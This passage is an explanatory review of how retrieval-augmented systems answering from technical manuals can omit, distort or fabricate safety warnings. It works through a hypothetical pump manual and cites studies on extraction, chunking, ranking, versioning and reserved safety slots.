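# Omission and hallucination in retrieval-augmented systems that answer from technical documentation

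## How these systems work and how manuals carry safety information

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions from a collection of documents. A search component fetches passages related to the question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Meta AI with introducing it in 2020. Without retrieval, a language model answers from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge becomes outdated and contains little detail about any one machine or software release. Giving the model the relevant pages helps with both problems, and the system's owner can update its answers by replacing a document.

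Technical documentation is an obvious use for retrieval-augmented systems. *RAGuard* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for maintenance crews on offshore wind farms. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (Palnikov and Gavrilova, 2026) describes an assistant built on the official documentation of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. A technician who gets a fluent paragraph from such an assistant may never open the manual. If the paragraph omits a warning or gives the wrong pressure, someone can get hurt. Safety here means protection from physical or operational hazards, whereas elsewhere in AI it often means stopping a model from helping with harmful requests.

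There seems to be little research on machinery manuals. Of the 128 highly cited studies that Brown and colleagues reviewed, about 10% concerned software engineering and about 9% medicine, and their list of domains doesn't include machinery or industrial maintenance. Much of the best evidence on missing and altered content comes from clinical guidelines and medical notes, and it may not apply unchanged to a pump manual.

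An invented pump manual makes the problem concrete. Its safety chapter, near the front, has four instructions for anyone about to open the pump:

- isolate the pump, which means shutting it off from the system around it;
- lock out the supply, so that nobody can switch it back on;
- wait 10 minutes;
- on units with an accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure), bleed valve V3 to 0 bar.

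Much later in the manual, the filter chapter gives the bolt torque (how hard to tighten the bolts) as 45 N·m, or 28 N·m for aluminium housings. A user asks how to change the filter.

The user has not mentioned the housing material or an accumulator, so an adequate answer has to cover every variant. It needs six facts: the four safety instructions and the two torque values. If the user had specified a cast-iron housing and no accumulator, four facts would have been enough. The required facts therefore depend on the question as well as the manual.

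### From files to an answer

The pipeline starts by converting each file, often a PDF or web page, into a plain sequence of characters. A PDF page consists largely of instructions for placing characters and lines at coordinates, so the extraction program has to infer the reading order and which characters form a heading, a table row or a caption. For the pump manual, this step turns laid-out pages with boxes, symbols and columns into text, along with any headings and page numbers the program preserved.

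The system then cuts this text into chunks, often a few hundred words long, which it stores and fetches as units. Walker and colleagues describe two settings that matter at this step, chunk size and overlap. Small chunks make it easier to match precise content but use more memory and slow the system, while large ones mix several subjects and match less precisely. They put overlap, the amount of text that neighbouring chunks share, at typically 25–50% of chunk size. With 400-word chunks, neighbours would share 100 to 200 words, so a cut is less likely to separate an important sentence from its surroundings. The pump manual would yield at least two chunks relevant to the filter question, one from each chapter.

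Embedding comes next. An encoder, itself a neural network, takes a chunk of text and produces a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system does this once for the whole collection and stores the lists in an index. When a question arrives, the system puts it through an encoder too, so that question and chunks can be compared as points in the same space. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors:

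s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. The closer the two vectors are in direction, the closer the value is to 1.

Search takes the question's embedding and the index, and produces a ranked list of chunks. Under the top-k rule only the k highest-ranked go forward. Walker and colleagues write the standard procedure as a choice of the set D′ of K chunks, out of the whole collection D, with the largest total similarity:

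RAG(q; K) = argmax Σ s(q, d), summing over d in D′, with D′ ⊆ D and |D′| = K

Because the total is a plain sum, the highest-scoring set is the K chunks with the highest individual scores. The formula has no term for how chunks complement one another. For example, two near-identical passages on filter bolts, each scoring 0.8, outrank one of those passages paired with a lockout instruction scoring 0.6.

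Embeddings are good at matching paraphrases but can be poor at matching codes such as "V3", so many systems add a keyword search. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Combining keyword and embedding search is called hybrid search. Walker and colleagues tested keyword search, embedding search and a weighted blend of their scores. Palnikov and Gavrilova instead merged the two lists of results by rank, using a method called Reciprocal Rank Fusion. For each list on which a chunk appears, the method adds 1/(c + r) to the chunk's score, where r is its rank on that list and c is a constant, commonly 60. With c = 60, a chunk ranked third on both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.0317. A chunk ranked first on one list and tenth on the other scores slightly less, at 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307.

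Some pipelines then rerank the shortlist, usually with a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one chunk together and scores their relevance. Embedding search compares texts that the encoder processed separately, so it can miss how a detail in one bears on a detail in the other. The cross-encoder is generally more accurate, but far too slow to run over a whole collection. In Palnikov and Gavrilova's main configuration, the search step retrieves 20 candidates and the generator receives two chunks, though they also ran versions with one and four. For the pump question, two chunks leave room for only one from the safety chapter and one from the filter chapter.

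In the last step, generation, the system gives the model a text called the context, which contains instructions, the retrieved chunks and the question. Walker and colleagues instruct the model to answer from the supplied passages and to admit when it does not know. Their prompt then has a section labelled as maintenance context, another labelled as safety context, and the user's question. In their plain RAG baseline, which has a single index, both sections hold the same passages. Palnikov and Gavrilova left out any instruction to answer only from the context, because they wanted to measure what additional training of the model contributed by itself. Designers therefore differ on how strictly to restrict the model to the documents, and a model can fall back on parametric knowledge whatever its instructions.

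The model writes its answer as new text. It can merge two sentences, reorder steps, shorten a list or turn a table into prose, and each of these changes can lose or alter information. Losses also accumulate from step to step. If extraction garbles a line or search misses a chunk, later steps can restore the information only from the model's general knowledge of pumps, which does not include the function of valve V3 on this particular pump.

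### How manuals carry warnings

In the United States, the main standard for warnings in manuals is ANSI Z535.6, which covers owner's manuals, service manuals, assembly instructions and similar printed or printable material. It first appeared in October 2006. According to the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA, 2023), the current edition was published on December 27, 2023. Kundinger (2008), a lawyer and mechanical engineer who sat on the subcommittee for the standard, explains in *ANSI Z535.6 and product safety* that each safety message must identify the hazard, its likely consequences and how to avoid it.

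Manufacturers' templates follow the same pattern. In *Structure of section-related safety notes*, from the industrial drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, a note begins with a signal word, followed by the type and source of the hazard, the possible consequences and the preventive measures. The instruction "bleed valve V3 to 0 bar" gives only the preventive measure. A full note would add that the accumulator holds fluid under pressure and that opening the housing could release it and cause serious injury. An answer that leaves out this reason still contains the required fact, but the reader has less reason to take the instruction seriously.

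The signal word indicates how serious the hazard is. Four words are in common use, but not all manufacturers define them the same way. The pump maker Wilo's *Safety signs, instructions, and text markups* differs from the American definitions in the lower two grades.

| Signal word | ANSI Z535.6, in Kundinger's account | Wilo |
|---|---|---|
| DANGER | Death or serious injury will result if the reader does not avoid the hazard | Death or serious injury |
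| WARNING | Death or serious injury could result | Injury, possibly serious |
| CAUTION | Minor or moderate injury could result | Property damage or total loss |
| NOTICE | Practices unrelated to personal injury | Useful information about handling the product |

In the American scheme, DANGER differs from WARNING only in the use of "will" instead of "could", so an answer that swaps the verbs changes the hazard's grade. CAUTION is more awkward because it means that a person may get hurt in the American scheme but that equipment may be damaged in Wilo's. Manuals tend to define their signal words near the front. The product regulation trade publication In Compliance Magazine advises manufacturers to do so in a safety section before or after the table of contents. A chunk from page 60 that contains the word CAUTION will not include that definition, and the model will presumably interpret the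 word in its usual sense. The problem is worse when a collection includes manuals from several makers.

The placement of safety messages also varies. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes four types in the 2023 edition. Supplemental directives are messages about other messages, such as an instruction to read everything before use. Grouped safety messages are collected in a document or section devoted mainly to safety. Section safety messages apply to a whole section, or to several paragraphs or procedures. Embedded safety messages apply to something as small as a single step or sentence.

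The ten-minute wait in the pump manual could take any of the last three forms. As written, it is a grouped message in the safety chapter. It would be a section message if it appeared at the start of the filter chapter and applied to every procedure there. It would be an embedded message, which needs no box or symbol, if the procedure itself said, "After isolating the pump, wait 10 minutes, then loosen the bolts." ANSI notes that the standard does not require any particular type, so two compliant manuals can put the same warning in different places, and people building a retrieval system cannot assume one layout.

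Technical writers increasingly favour embedded warnings. Before 2006, Kundinger recalls, writers borrowed the block format of on-product labels, and manuals with ten pages of consecutive warning blocks were not uncommon. The In Compliance Magazine article *Best Practices for Manuals within Your Product Safety Strategy* attributes the change to research showing that people tend to skip warnings that interrupt the text too much, which makes it more effective to work the message into the procedure. This is sensible for human readers but has mixed effects on retrieval systems. A warning inside a step is likely to stay in the same chunk as that step, but a program looking for boxes and signal words has fewer of them to find.

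The international counterpart is IEC/IEEE 82079-1, *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), published jointly by the International Electrotechnical Commission, the engineering association IEEE and the standards organisation ISO. It covers products from a can of paint to an industrial plant. It distinguishes conceptual information, which users need to understand, from instructional information, which they follow, and reference information, which they look up. Changing the pump's filter requires all three: what an accumulator does, the order of the steps and the torque values. The standard's part on safety-related information has separate clauses for safety notes, warning messages and the location of safety-related information.

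The same standard lists completeness and correctness as separate qualities of good instructions, alongside minimalism and conciseness. Manual writers have long had to balance these qualities against one another. A RAG system makes this trade-off again for every question, usually with nobody checking the result.

A safety chapter at the front of a manual also depends on readers starting there. In Compliance Magazine recommends a boxed notice on the cover urging people to read the manual and the warning labels before using the product. Electronic documents weaken the assumption that readers start at the front. ANSI's account of Z535.7-2024, a newer standard for electronic media, notes that users may not go through such material page by page, may reach it from several entry points, and may be unable to view all the relevant parts at once. Question answering is an extreme case, because a user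 who asks about filters sees one paragraph, and sees the safety chapter only if the system includes it.

### Omission, distortion and fabrication

An omission is a required fact that appears somewhere in the documents but is missing from the answer. If the manufacturer never wrote down that the accumulator needs bleeding, its absence from the answer is a defect in the manual, not an omission. Leaving the manual's page on paint colours out of an answer about filters is not an omission either, because the answer doesn't require it. A fact counts as omitted whether search failed to retrieve it or the model had it in context and left it out, and the answer alone does not show which happened.

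Distortion is content that comes from the documents but with a changed value, strength, condition or scope. The value changes if ten minutes becomes two, and the strength changes if "must" becomes "should". Telling every owner to bleed V3, including those whose pumps have no accumulator, drops a condition. Giving 28 N·m as the torque for all housings widens the scope of a figure meant for aluminium ones. Technical text leaves little room for such changes. Palnikov and Gavrilova sorted their questions into those that tolerate a paraphrase and those that need a near-literal answer, such as a file path or a version name. Of the 785 questions in their test set, 475 needed a near-literal answer. They tested software documentation, but torques and valve numbers have to be reproduced just as exactly.

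Fabrication is content with no basis in the retrieved text. If an answer includes a step to replace a gasket, and no retrieved chunk mentions a gasket, the model has fabricated that step. Writers often use "hallucination" to cover both fabrication and distortion, but usually not omission. Brown and colleagues, who used a RAG system to help extract data for their review, warn that it may generate information that does not exist. They also warn of a separate problem, that the passages it retrieves may lack key data. They cross-checked its output for these reasons.

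These failures correspond to three questions that people easily confuse: whether the answer is true, whether the retrieved text supports it, and whether it is complete. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, and completeness is the share of required facts that the answer contains.

Whether a statement is true is separate from whether the retrieved text supports it. Suppose search misses the safety chapter and the model adds a ten-minute wait anyway, because many machines need one. The wait is correct for this pump, but the retrieved text does not support it, so it is by definition a fabrication. For a pump that needs a different wait, the model would give the wrong figure just as fluently. An answer can also be faithful to the manual but false if it repeats a misprint.

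Palnikov and Gavrilova had a language model grade each answer for groundedness, meaning support from the context without unsupported additions, and for correctness, which in their study means only accuracy with respect to the provided context. The grading model received just the question, that context and the answer, so it could not detect the omission of a warning that the search had never retrieved. Their third measure, word overlap with a reference answer, does respond to missing content, but it counts words and gives "10" no more weight than any other.

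Two hypothetical answers to the filter question illustrate these distinctions. Answer A lists three steps: isolate the pump, lock out the supply and tighten the bolts to 45 N·m. Answer B covers all six points but gives the waiting time as 2 minutes.

| Required fact | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the pump | Present | Present |
| Lock out the supply | Present | Present |
| Wait 10 minutes | Missing | Changed to 2 minutes |
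| With an accumulator, bleed valve V3 to 0 bar | Missing | Present |
| Tighten bolts to 45 N·m | Present | Present |
| For aluminium housings, 28 N·m | Missing | Present |

Answer B has one distortion, a change of value. It is dangerous because the user would open the pump after a fifth of the prescribed time. It is also easy to catch, because anyone who compares the answer with the manual will see that the numbers conflict.

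Answer A omits three of the six required facts, and nothing in it contradicts the manual. Its torque figure, 45 N·m, is harder to classify. The filter chapter gives that figure, so a claim-by-claim check against the text would pass it, but it is about 60% too high for a pump with an aluminium housing, which needs 28 N·m. One could call this a distortion of scope, since a value with an exception now looks universal. It is simpler to count it once, as the omission of the 28 N·m figure, because the 45 N·m claim is in the manual and only the exception is missing. A checker needs to know what the answer should have contained to find this error.

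## How document preparation separates warnings from the steps they govern

Before anyone asks about the filter, the system has converted the pump manual to text and split it into chunks. Either step can remove a warning or separate it from its procedure. The loss is hard to notice afterwards because comparing the answer with the retrieved text reveals no conflict.

### What text extraction loses

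Manuals put some safety information in pictures. A pump manual from the equipment maker Graco instructs readers to follow the Pressure Relief Procedure "whenever you see this symbol". Plain text extraction keeps that sentence but drops the symbol, so any step marked only with the symbol loses its warning. Graco's *GTX 2000EX*, a sprayer repair manual, uses an exclamation mark for general warnings and hazard symbols for the risks of particular procedures, and readers are supposed to refer back to the warnings at the front.

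Colour and type style are also lost when a program extracts plain text. If a manual prints the steps for pressurised units in red, the extracted text doesn't show which steps those are. A line that an editor struck out looks like a valid instruction if the program ignores the strikethrough. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test for this error in *ParseBench-2*, a benchmark for extraction programs.

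The meaning of a footnote or table cell depends on its position. Suppose the pump manual gives 45 N·m in a torque table and puts the 28 N·m for aluminium housings in a footnote. The program may place the footnote several paragraphs away from the table, or read the raised footnote number as a digit and turn 45 into 451. *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026) sorts extraction failures on 916 real-world tables into nine types, including omission, misalignment and wrongly merged cells. A misaligned row could put 28 N·m next to the wrong housing. Splitting tables into blocks first and using image tools to bring out faint structure raised similarity to the correct table by 1.89 points overall and by 5.66 points on large tables, which are especially difficult to process in one pass.

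*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much such errors affect answers, using a benchmark called OHRBench. OCR, optical character recognition, here covers the whole conversion of a page image into text. The benchmark has 8,561 pages from seven fields, including manuals, and 8,498 questions. Zhang and colleagues ran the same questions over text that human annotators had corrected and over the output of six extraction tools. Two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, wrote the answers. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap with a short reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

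| What the question depends on | Corrected text | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MinerU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45.0 | 40.6 | 41.4 |
| Tables | 34.6 | 31.1 | 28.5 |
| Reading order | 18.7 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| All questions | 36.1 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model that reads page images, was the best tool overall, but scores with its output were still five points, or 14%, lower than with corrected text. They fell by more than half on reading-order questions, which require joining paragraphs that the page layout has separated. A warning that continues in the next column needs this kind of joining. MinerU, which restores the order with rules, lost very little on these questions. Scores were low even with corrected text, partly because the answering models were small and received only two chunks, so the relative losses are more informative than the absolute scores.

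*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models, with releases up to September 2026, on 1,475 pages. Each page has a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a version made from real photographs or screenshots. The best model averaged 79.7 out of 100 across the three versions. Across models, scores were on average 11.6 points lower on the real-world images than on the clean ones. In one example, a model dropped a row label and its 25% weight from a table but kept the neighbouring labels and all the scores. A maintenance crew's photocopied manual is probably closer to the degraded pages than to the clean ones.

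Doulcet and colleagues report a higher best score, 90.1 out of 100, though on different pages and with a different scoring method. They work for LlamaIndex, whose product LlamaParse took first place. More usefully, they show that an overall score can hide a serious error. On one page, a tool added a percentage table that was not in the document. An older metric gave both this output and a correct one 98.6, while theirs gave the faulty output 58.7 and the correct one 100. Neither of these 2026 benchmarks measures the answers that a RAG system writes afterwards, so they don't show how much of OHRBench's 14% loss remains.

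### Where chunking makes the cut

Even perfect extraction leaves the problem of chunking. Suppose the four instructions for opening the pump form section 2.4 of the manual, and the filter chapter comes fifty pages later. A program that cuts every 400 words puts section 2.4 in, say, the ninth chunk. The sixtieth chunk contains this:

> Changing the filter. See 2.4. Loosen the bolts and lift the cover. Replace the filter element. Refit the cover and tighten the bolts to 45 N·m, or 28 N·m for aluminium housings.

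Every sentence in the chunk is correct, and the procedure looks complete. But the chunk does not mention that the pump may hold fluid under pressure, or that anything must be done before loosening the bolts. Overlap between neighbouring chunks does not help, because 200 shared words reach back only half a page and the warning is fifty pages away.

A cut can also fall inside a warning. If a chunk ends after "on units with an accumulator", the next one begins with the instruction to bleed valve V3, without that condition. *Vision-Guided Chunking Is All You Need* (2025) guards against this by having a model divide the document and requiring it to keep numbered steps and lists in one chunk, however long they are. For the pump, this rule would keep the four safety instructions together and the filter steps together, but the two groups would still be in separate chunks.

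The only remaining connection is the phrase "See 2.4". A human reader turns back to that section, but a basic RAG pipeline embeds the phrase like any other text. Real manuals depend heavily on such references. Graco's instructions for a filter kit begin with "Relieve pressure, page 1" and refer the reader to another manual for further warnings. A different Graco pump manual sends the reader to page 11 for a procedure that keeps the equipment from starting unexpectedly. If the chunks have no page numbers, the system cannot match these references to the right text. In the pump manual with the missing symbol, the instructions for releasing pressure are in "the appropriate system manual", which may not be in the collection.

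Software can follow references when their form is predictable. *DeepSpecs* (2025) describes a system for 5G mobile network specifications, where a typical reference names both a clause and a document. The system retrieves passages, searches them for this pattern, and uses the two numbers to look up the clause. References such as "page 11" or "the system manual" would need more interpretation. *CRAwLeR* (2026), on legal texts, notes that it is difficult to work out which other document a reference points to, and covers only references one step long. When a filter procedure refers to section 2.4, which refers to an appendix on accumulators, reaching the appendix takes two steps.

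Conditions get lost in much the same way when a manual states them only once. The cover of the GTX 2000EX manual limits the sprayer to water-based materials, and a chunk from the repair pages won't repeat that. Instructions also commonly depend on the model number. Graco's *Gear Reducer Replacement Kit* lists one part number for E-Flo 2000, 3000 and 4000 pumps and another for the E-Flo 1500. A chunk with only the installation steps appears to apply to all four. If the pump manual put the V3 instruction under the heading "Units with accumulator" and the chunk lost that heading, the instruction would seem to apply to every pump, a distortion of condition introduced before the language model generated any text.

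### Page images and the Cessna 172 manual

One way to avoid extraction errors is to skip extraction. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, did this with the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. Their system stores each page as an image. A model called ColQwen2 divides the image into patches and computes an embedding for each patch. When a question arrives, the system compares each small piece of the question with every patch on a page and adds up the best matches:

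s(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th piece of the question and pⱼ is the embedding of the j-th patch of the page. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that can read images, then receives the five highest-scoring pages and writes the answer. Symbols, colours and table layouts reach the model this way.

To test the search, Ha and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write 400 questions with answers from the manual, 100 each on procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications. Two researchers and two certified technicians reviewed them. The five pages retrieved for each question included 93.4% of the needed pages overall. The figure was 100% for specifications, 95% for procedures, 94.5% for cautions and 84% for diagrams. The first page alone included only 77.5% of the needed pages for cautions and 47.3% for diagrams.

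The score for cautions is encouraging but fairly narrow in scope. A typical test question was which caution applies when installing the GIA63, an avionics unit, so the person asking would already know that a caution exists. The score doesn't cover a technician who asks only how to install the unit and may not know that there is a caution.

The GIA63 question was also one of the failures. The procedure began on page 333 of the PDF, two figures followed, and the caution was on page 336. The search did not return page 336 because the system embeds every page separately and keeps no record of which pages belong to the same procedure. Using page images solves the problem of missing symbols, but it still splits the document into one chunk per page, which can separate a caution from its procedure.

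In another failure, a question about removing a VHF radio antenna required page 337 of the manual, but the search returned page 338, which had only a diagram, and four other wrong pages. Without page 337, GPT-4.1 wrote a removal procedure from the drawings. It omitted the manual's first step, setting the MASTER switch to OFF. It also fabricated the order of steps, starting with disconnecting the cable, whereas the manual has the technician remove the screws first and then pull the antenna away to disconnect it.

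It's unclear how common such answers are. Ha and colleagues scored 100 answers by their similarity in meaning to the reference answers, with an average of 87.2%, but did not count missing steps. They identify one cause in the manual. Its figure numbers repeat, so every chapter has a "Figure 201", and procedures refer to figures by number without giving their titles, which leaves a search by meaning with little text to match.

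*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) also reported a problem with procedures that cross a page. It tested the same kind of search with eight questions on the maintenance manual and parts catalogue of a Lycoming aircraft engine, 279 pages in all. When asked about removing a cylinder, the system did not retrieve the full procedure because it continued on the following page.

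### Better cuts and added context

A simple improvement is to split the text at its headings. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, Taiwo and Yusoff (2026) compared heading-based chunks with fixed-size chunks and two other methods on 60 questions. The 60 documents came from an industrial collection at Nigeria LNG and included safety operating procedures, table-heavy reports and piping diagrams.

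Heading-based chunks were best at getting one relevant passage near the top of the results. Their mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant chunk, was 0.644, against 0.575 for fixed-size chunks. But fixed-size chunks did better on F1 over the first five results, which rises as more of the relevant chunks are retrieved. They scored 0.183, against 0.152 for heading-based chunks. Taiwo and Yusoff attribute this largely to differences in chunk size. Still, answering the filter question requires passages from two chapters, so finding one relevant passage isn't enough. All four methods did poorly on piping diagrams.

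The benefit of splitting documents at headings also depends on the chunking method it is compared with. In *Upgrade the Retriever First*, Mangla (2026) found that chunks cut at headings scored higher than 512-character chunks, by 7.5 points on research papers and 3.1 points on software documentation. On the software documentation, however, chunks cut at headings scored 2.9 points lower than somewhat longer overlapping chunks.

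A system can also copy the headings into the chunk, so that the filter chunk begins with "Pump manual > Maintenance > Units with accumulator > Changing the filter". Adding any text changes a chunk's embedding, so an improvement might not come from the meaning of the headings. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, controlled for this by giving some chunks heading paths from unrelated documents. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, real headings beat unrelated ones by only 0.010 on Wikipedia articles and 0.016 on research papers. Cutting at section boundaries contributed two to four times as much as adding the headings.

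The AI developer Anthropic proposed a more elaborate addition in *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024). A language model receives the whole document and one chunk, and writes a short context for that chunk, usually 50 to 100 tokens (word pieces). The system puts this context in front of the chunk before computing the embedding and keyword index. For the filter chunk, the model might write that the passage comes from the maintenance chapter for a pump that can store pressure.

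In Anthropic's tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, the new embeddings reduced the share of relevant passages missing from the first 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding the keyword index reduced it to 2.9%, and adding reranking reduced it to 1.9%.

Later tests have been less favourable. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) reports better search results when the method includes reranking, but no significant difference in the answers. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) finds that a related technique, which works the surrounding text into the chunk's embedding, generally helps search across a collection. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that fixed-size chunks with generated context ranked below plain chunks cut at section boundaries.

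Mangla's results help explain the disagreement. He compared free heading paths with model-written titles, summaries, keywords and questions for each chunk. The model-written text performed about as well as Anthropic's method. On research papers, ordinary hybrid search found 5.5 points more of the needed evidence with the model-written text than with heading paths. That advantage shrank to 1.5 points with a stronger embedding model and to 0.4 with a reranker. The model-written text seems to make up for weak search, so a team with good search may gain little from it.

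These experiments mostly measure whether search finds a chunk. For safety, it also matters whether the answering model receives the added text. A heading such as "Units with accumulator" can improve search, but the model can't use it if the system removes it before generation. Context written by a model may also misstate a condition. Anthropic suggests giving the answering model the added context but keeping it distinct from the original chunk, which seems sensible for manuals. Its standard prompt has no instruction to mention hazards, so a developer would have to add one.

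### Storing the link itself

A more direct solution is to record which warnings belong to which steps. Each chunk already has a metadata record, a set of labels that the system stores alongside the text. For the filter chunk, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Heading path | Maintenance > Filter > Changing the filter |
| Required first, all units | Section 2.4: isolate, lock out, wait 10 minutes |
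| Required first, units with accumulator | Section 2.4: bleed valve V3 to 0 bar |
| Applies to | Models and serial numbers |
| Edition | Revision C, replaces revision B |

A program could fill in some of these fields from references like "See 2.4", and a technical writer could add links that the manual only implies. When search finds the filter chunk, the system can fetch section 2.4 by its identifier, even if that section would have ranked too low to reach the model. Simple rules can then attach the warning to the finished answer.

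None of the studies above tested stored links for warnings. The nearest equivalent is Ha and Islam's engine system, which has a table of the tools that each maintenance task requires. They built it partly by hand, matching each bolt or screw in the manual to its size in the parts catalogue. The system returned the correct tools for six of the eight questions and left tools out for the other two. On the cylinder question, it returned the right tools even though the search had missed part of the procedure. A stored link should do the same for a safety warning. The system looked for the task name in the generated answer, and the answers did not name the section and task consistently. Keying the table to the retrieved chunk's identifier would avoid that weakness, but eight questions are too few to estimate the approach's reliability.

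### Superseded editions

A well-prepared chunk is dangerous if it comes from the wrong edition. Suppose revision B of the pump manual told users to wait 5 minutes, revision C raised this to 10, and the collection contains both. The two chunks differ by one number, so their embeddings are almost identical. If the system retrieves the revision B chunk and answers 5 minutes, the answer will match the retrieved text but be wrong for the pump.

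*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly ordinary search handles questions about a specific software version. One question asked about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library, but the setting first appeared in 2.1. The search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven, because pages for later versions discuss the setting at length and the "2.0" in the question had too little influence on the embedding to outweigh them.

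Their remedy is to label every chunk with its document and version, work out which version the question concerns, and search only there. They tested it with 869 questions on 882 versions of software documents and 547 questions on amended British laws. Organising and filtering the collection by version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points over ordinary search. The full system, which also stores a list of changes between versions, reached up to 94.4% on the software questions. Most of this can be done with simple methods. A plain metadata filter scored 85.5%, almost the same as a more complex graph without the list of changes, which scored 86.1%. Reading version numbers from file names and headers worked about as well as having a language model extract them. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) applies the same idea to American criminal statutes and sentencing manuals, labelling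 each chunk with its year so that the search can select the relevant edition.

These gains are far larger than those from headings or generated context, though most of the questions were designed to depend on the version. The method also works only if the version is known. PyTorch users often state theirs, but someone asking about a pump may not know its revision or serial number, and the system would have to prompt for it.

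Keeping only the newest edition isn't always safe, because an older pump may have different valves and still need the manual that came with it. Manufacturers also issue service bulletins, which can change a single value and leave the rest of the manual in force. A label on the whole file can't show which value changed, so the bulletin has to replace the affected chunk or link to it. Ha and colleagues note that their system must recompute its page embeddings whenever Cessna revises the manual. Stored warning links also need updating, since a revision can renumber section 2.4 and leave the filter chunk pointing to the wrong instructions.

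## How retrieval leaves safety passages out

Suppose the prepared pump manual is the current edition and has all four safety instructions in one chunk, section 2.4. Only a stored link from the filter procedure is missing, so whether the user learns about the ten-minute wait depends on how section 2.4 ranks against every other chunk in the collection.

### Why a general warning ranks low

Similarity search favours chunks on the same subject as the question. For "How do I change the pump's filter?", it favours the filter procedure, the parts list and the troubleshooting entry for a clogged filter. Section 2.4, on isolating, locking out and bleeding the pump, also applies because changing the filter involves opening the pump. But the section covers every job that does so and is unlikely to mention filters, so the search may miss it.

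For a question q and a single chunk d, leaving ties aside, the top-k rule means:

d reaches the model if and only if |{d′ in D : s(q, d′) > s(q, d)}| < k

In other words, fewer than k chunks in the collection D may score higher than d. Some invented scores show the effect with k = 5:

| Rank | Chunk | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the filter | 0.84 |
| 2 | Filter parts list | 0.79 |
| 3 | Troubleshooting a clogged filter | 0.76 |
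| 4 | Changing the filter on another pump model | 0.73 |
| 5 | Filter inspection intervals | 0.70 |
| 9 | Section 2.4, before opening the pump | 0.58 |

The model never receives section 2.4, and nothing in its context shows that a ninth chunk existed. Section 2.4 would have been retrieved with the same score of 0.58 if only four chunks had scored higher. Adding more manuals brings in more filter chunks, so the rank of section 2.4 can only stay the same or get worse. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) measured this crowding on simulated company documents. As they enlarged the collection from 5,000 documents to about 512,000, the share of needed documents that appeared in the first ten results fell for both keyword and embedding search.

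Keyword search doesn't help much here. Section 2.4 shares only one meaningful word with the question, "pump", and BM25 gives it little weight because it appears throughout the manual. Hybrid search merges two lists that both rank the section low. A reranker might rank the section higher, but only if it is already on the shortlist.

Similarly, the theorem that solves a mathematical problem may share almost no wording with it. Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* to argue that embedding search alone is insufficient for complex requests. Connecting the filter question to the lockout rule also requires inferring that changing the filter means opening the pump, which must be isolated first.

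### How misses compound

An answer about the filter needs more than one passage, and search has to find them all. If search finds each passage with independent probability p, it finds all n with probability pⁿ. With four passages and 90% recall, that is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so search would miss at least one needed passage for about one such question in three.

Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured how often search finds all the documents a request needs. The study searched descriptions of software tools, not manuals, but the set must be complete there too, because an agent (a model that takes actions in a loop) can't finish a task if one necessary tool is missing. The table shows results for one embedding model on 7,961 requests, with ten results per request. The middle column raises the single-tool success rate to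 the power of the number of tools.

| Tools needed | Expected if misses were independent | Complete sets found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 67% |
| 2 | 45% | 43% |
| 3 | 30% | 17% |
| 4 or more | 20% or less | 13% |

Real performance fell faster than the formula predicts. Requests for several tools may be harder in other ways, and all the tools compete for the same ten places. Average recall reflects little of this drop. On requests that needed two or more tools, the four embedding-based methods that Zhang compared still found 53–61% of the necessary tools.

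In a follow-up with 60 tasks, an agent succeeded on all 21 for which search had found the complete set of tools, and on 2 of the other 39. When Zhang supplied the correct tools for those 39, the agent succeeded on 26. A missing tool tends to make the task fail visibly, but a model can still write a filter procedure that looks finished when a lockout rule is missing.

### RAGuard and reserved slots

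One remedy is to stop safety passages from competing with technical ones. In RAGuard, the system for offshore wind maintenance, Walker and colleagues put safety documents in a separate index. The system sends each question to both indexes and reserves a fixed number of places in the context for each:

K = k_know + k_safe

With k_know = 3 and k_safe = 7, the model gets the three highest-scoring technical passages and the seven highest-scoring safety passages, regardless of how scores compare between the two groups.

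An extension called SafetyClamp starts with a larger pool of candidates, for example 25. It fills the reserved technical and safety slots first, then gives any remaining slots to the highest-scoring candidates of either kind.

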